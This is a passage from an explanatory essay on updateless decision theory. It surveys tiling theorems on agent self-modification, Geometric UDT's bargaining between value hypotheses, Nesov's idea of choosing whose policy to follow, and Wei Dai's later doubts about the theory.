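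The result for UDT1.1 needs one assumption, *Policy Fairness*, which is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A policy that includes rewiring is then worth as much as its effective policy, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to rewire itself. The authors find this unsatisfying because UDT1.1 chooses everything in one enormous calculation, so no part of it has to trust another. They want results that also hold when the agent can't predict at an earlier moment what it will do at a later one, a requirement they call the *Vingean Principle*.

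UDT1 is closer to this because it chooses one output at a time. But it can prefer to modify itself when separate choices lead to a worse policy, as in the matching game where both players press the less valuable button. The paper's second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when judged individually. Together with Policy Fairness, this implies that UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The authors acknowledge that the result depends mostly on this assumption.

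Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its later self. Suppose that on Monday a robot could rewire itself so that it pays Omega on Friday. The proof compares this with leaving Friday's decision alone:

1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then paying on Friday anyway. This is the *Fine-Grained Fairness* assumption.
2. That pair of choices is worth no more than the best pair available, made up of an ordinary action on Monday and some answer on Friday.
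3. The robot expects to do at least as well if Friday's self picks the Friday half of the best pair, even though it doesn't know which answer that is. The paper calls this *Faith in Joint Argmax*.
4. The answer that looks best when Friday is considered alone is also the Friday half of the best pair (*Action Coordination*), and the robot knows that Friday's self will follow UDT1 (*Knowledge of Decision Procedure*).
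5. Some ordinary action on Monday is therefore worth at least as much as rewiring.

A fifth assumption, *Limited Self-Modification*, says that each rewiring can change only one answer and can't force further rewiring. An appendix proves a fourth theorem, with the same conclusion, from slightly different assumptions about steps 3 and 4.

The paper presents these results as sketches and acknowledges that step 3 is demanding, because the robot must know how good Friday's answer will be before it knows the answer, like a chess player who knows the value of a move he hasn't found yet. The proof also lets the robot's probabilities refer to themselves without dealing with the paradoxes this can cause. It also assumes that rewiring always works as intended and that the agent has no uncertainty about its own calculations of the kind that led Dai to UDT2.

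Before the paper appeared, a commenter had raised a different objection to step 1 with Demski. Deciding on Monday to rewire oneself and deciding on Friday to pay are separate events, and they may be correlated with different things. For example, a person might program a machine today that makes its own choice a thousand years later, with vastly more computing power. The person's choice probably resembles other people's choices, while the machine's probably resembles those of other machines, so the person may not want to leave the decision to the machine. Demski replied that any tiling result has to assume that the world responds to what an agent does and not to how it reaches its decision. That assumption is reasonable for an idealised theorem, but the commenter doubted that it often holds in practice.

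The theorems also use the same prior before and after the modification. An agent that gives Lizard World too much weight can satisfy all the assumptions and go on obeying the lizards forever. Tiling shows that the agent endorses its rule by its own standards, which isn't evidence that it started with sensible weights.

### An earlier self with other values

If the policy is chosen from a much earlier state of knowledge, it is unclear whether it should serve the agent's earlier values or its present ones. Ngo first tried having the earlier self choose a policy that takes the later self's values as an input. But the earlier self would then have to weigh the values of many possible later selves against one another, and there is no standard way to do so. He later suggested that the agent might have to go back to its earlier preferences too. These would include preferences about how its values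 should change, so the earlier self might tell the present one to want something else. Ngo didn't think this much stranger than being told to act differently, since people get their values from somewhere too.

He gave an example with two worlds, one where lollipops are easy to make and one where paperclips are. An agent that wants only paperclips finds itself in the lollipop world, where it meets an agent that wants only lollipops. The lollipop agent says it had committed to hand over everything in the paperclip world if the paperclip agent would do the same in the lollipop world.

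Suppose each agent's resources make ten of the easy item or one of the hard one, and the two worlds were equally likely beforehand. Without the deal, the first agent averages 5.5 paperclips. With it, the agent gets none here and 20 in the other world, an average of 10, so a UDT agent accepts. Ngo thought this was fine, and compared it to letting the policy favour worlds in which one's values are easy to satisfy. A critic worried that such an agent would give in to every appeal of this kind. Ngo replied that an agent can accept some deals and still refuse others, such as one that pays off only if 1 + 1 = 3.

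*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) shows how uncertainty about values can stop an updateless agent from learning. An AI's designers know that people value either puppies or rainbows, and consider both equally likely. The AI will find out which soon after it is switched on. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. If people care only about their own universe, making whatever they turn out to value is worth 95 on average and always making rainbows is worth 50, so UDT behaves as though it had learned.

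The answer changes if people also care, just as strongly, about what the AI would have made in the other case:

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whatever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski's remedy is to treat the two hypotheses as bargainers. If they can't agree, each gets what it would get from an updating agent. If they can, the AI chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. Making more rainbows means making fewer puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses. The AI therefore keeps to the fallback and makes whatever it learns people value.

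One reader thought that always making rainbows was correct under the example's assumptions, because if people care about both cases equally, it doesn't matter which is actual, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that this is right if the 50–50 split is what people want, but not if it expresses doubt about what they want, because then they have one set of values and would prefer an AI that is sure to respect them. The reply explains why someone might give up five points of expected value, but it relies on a standard other than expected value. The method also has a technical weakness. If one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues, no policy can benefit both, and the product is zero for every policy that harms neither.

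### Choosing whom to follow

Vladimir Nesov describes forgetting as turning into a more ignorant agent, or at least letting such an agent decide. Pure UDT offers no choice about how much to forget, because it always goes back to the beginning. But an agent that knows too little can't work out a good policy, or even write one down. In practice, somebody has to decide how much to forget, and Nesov regards this as a decision about whose policy to follow. Anything that can produce a policy could be a candidate, including an earlier self, a moral principle, or the knowledge that two agents have in common. The candidate might even have forgotten the agent's original preferences, if the agent would still think it a good idea to follow its policy.

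This makes the starting point open to argument, whereas UDT1 assumes it. It also brings back the original difficulty. In week 100 of the repeated mugging, the agent can follow the self that existed before the toss, which pays, or the self that had just heard "heads", which refuses. If it looks at what each would do and chooses with its present knowledge, it will follow the one that saves it $100. Nesov therefore says that the agent must choose its guide by the guide's nature, without looking at the policy that guide would choose. This prevents the agent from picking whichever guide suits it, but leaves open which guide to prefer.

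### Being rational, being built and being adopted

The repeated mugging separates three questions that people often conflate when they argue about updatelessness: whether it is rational, whether one would build an agent that way, and whether agents would adopt it.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that the agent in week 100 has a reason to pay *now* only if it accepts some unusual claim about reality. It might accept that the tails world exists too, that its choice can help determine which world is real, or that it is an abstract calculation that might be running inside Omega's forecast. The post's test case is an AI that someone blackmails as soon as it comes into existence, before it can commit itself.

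A critic pointed to poker, where the best strategy may tell a player to roll a die and fold on certain numbers, and she can do so without believing in other worlds. The post's author replied that a poker player can usually adopt her strategy beforehand and benefit from it later, but the new AI can't. I think the author is right that a high average, judged from before the toss, doesn't by itself give the agent in the heads world a reason to pay.

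Dai's idea that the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world would give it one. But the post's author doubts that anyone cares about a world they believe is unreal, and by week 100 many people would share that doubt.

A designer chooses before the agent faces anything, so she can favour a policy for its average results without asking what the agent should think later. But she has no reason to make the agent reason from complete ignorance. If she already knows that the coin landed heads, she will build an agent that refuses. She may also be unsure which prior to give it. Demski imagines designers who have narrowed their own prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would want the agent to find out which candidate is right and update on the answer, even if it were updateless about everything else.

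Adoption also depends on timing. An updating agent that hears about Omega before the toss has good reason to rewrite itself so that it will pay every week. If it first considers the matter in week 3, it already knows the result, so it has no reason to start paying for this coin, though it might still commit to paying on future coins. Agents that rewrite themselves would therefore tend to become updateless from then on, keeping what they had already learned. The tiling theorems are about agents that already follow UDT, so they don't show that an updating agent would go back to an older prior.

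### Dai's latest view

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists problems that he had hoped to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory, and says that most of them are wide open. In a later comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he describes progress as "significantly stalled". He still knows of no strong argument for preferring functional decision theory to UDT, and thinks functional decision theory is more prominent mainly because it was published in an academic paper and Yudkowsky supported it.

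In the same comment he says that ignoring observations, one kind of updatelessness, fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist. Ignoring the results of calculations, the other kind, lacks that support because it "seemingly makes no sense" to suppose that impossible worlds also exist. He adds that UDT2 was an attempt to make agents ignore such results, but "in a not very satisfying way".

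Dai is also unsure that an agent should think of itself as an algorithm. In a reply to DiGiovanni in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, he says that an AI with access to its source code could at least define the consequences of its choice as whatever follows logically from its program returning a certain output. But people don't know their own source code, and he doesn't know how to apply the theory to them, so he suspects the approach may be wrong. He adds that thinking of agents as physical objects doesn't seem to help either.

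For his own decisions, Dai relies mostly on common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory, which assumes causal reasoning. His best guess is that people's decisions have very little logical connection with one another, because so many influences go into each one. If so, there might be few agents whose choices depend on a typical person's choice, other than copies of that person in other possible universes.
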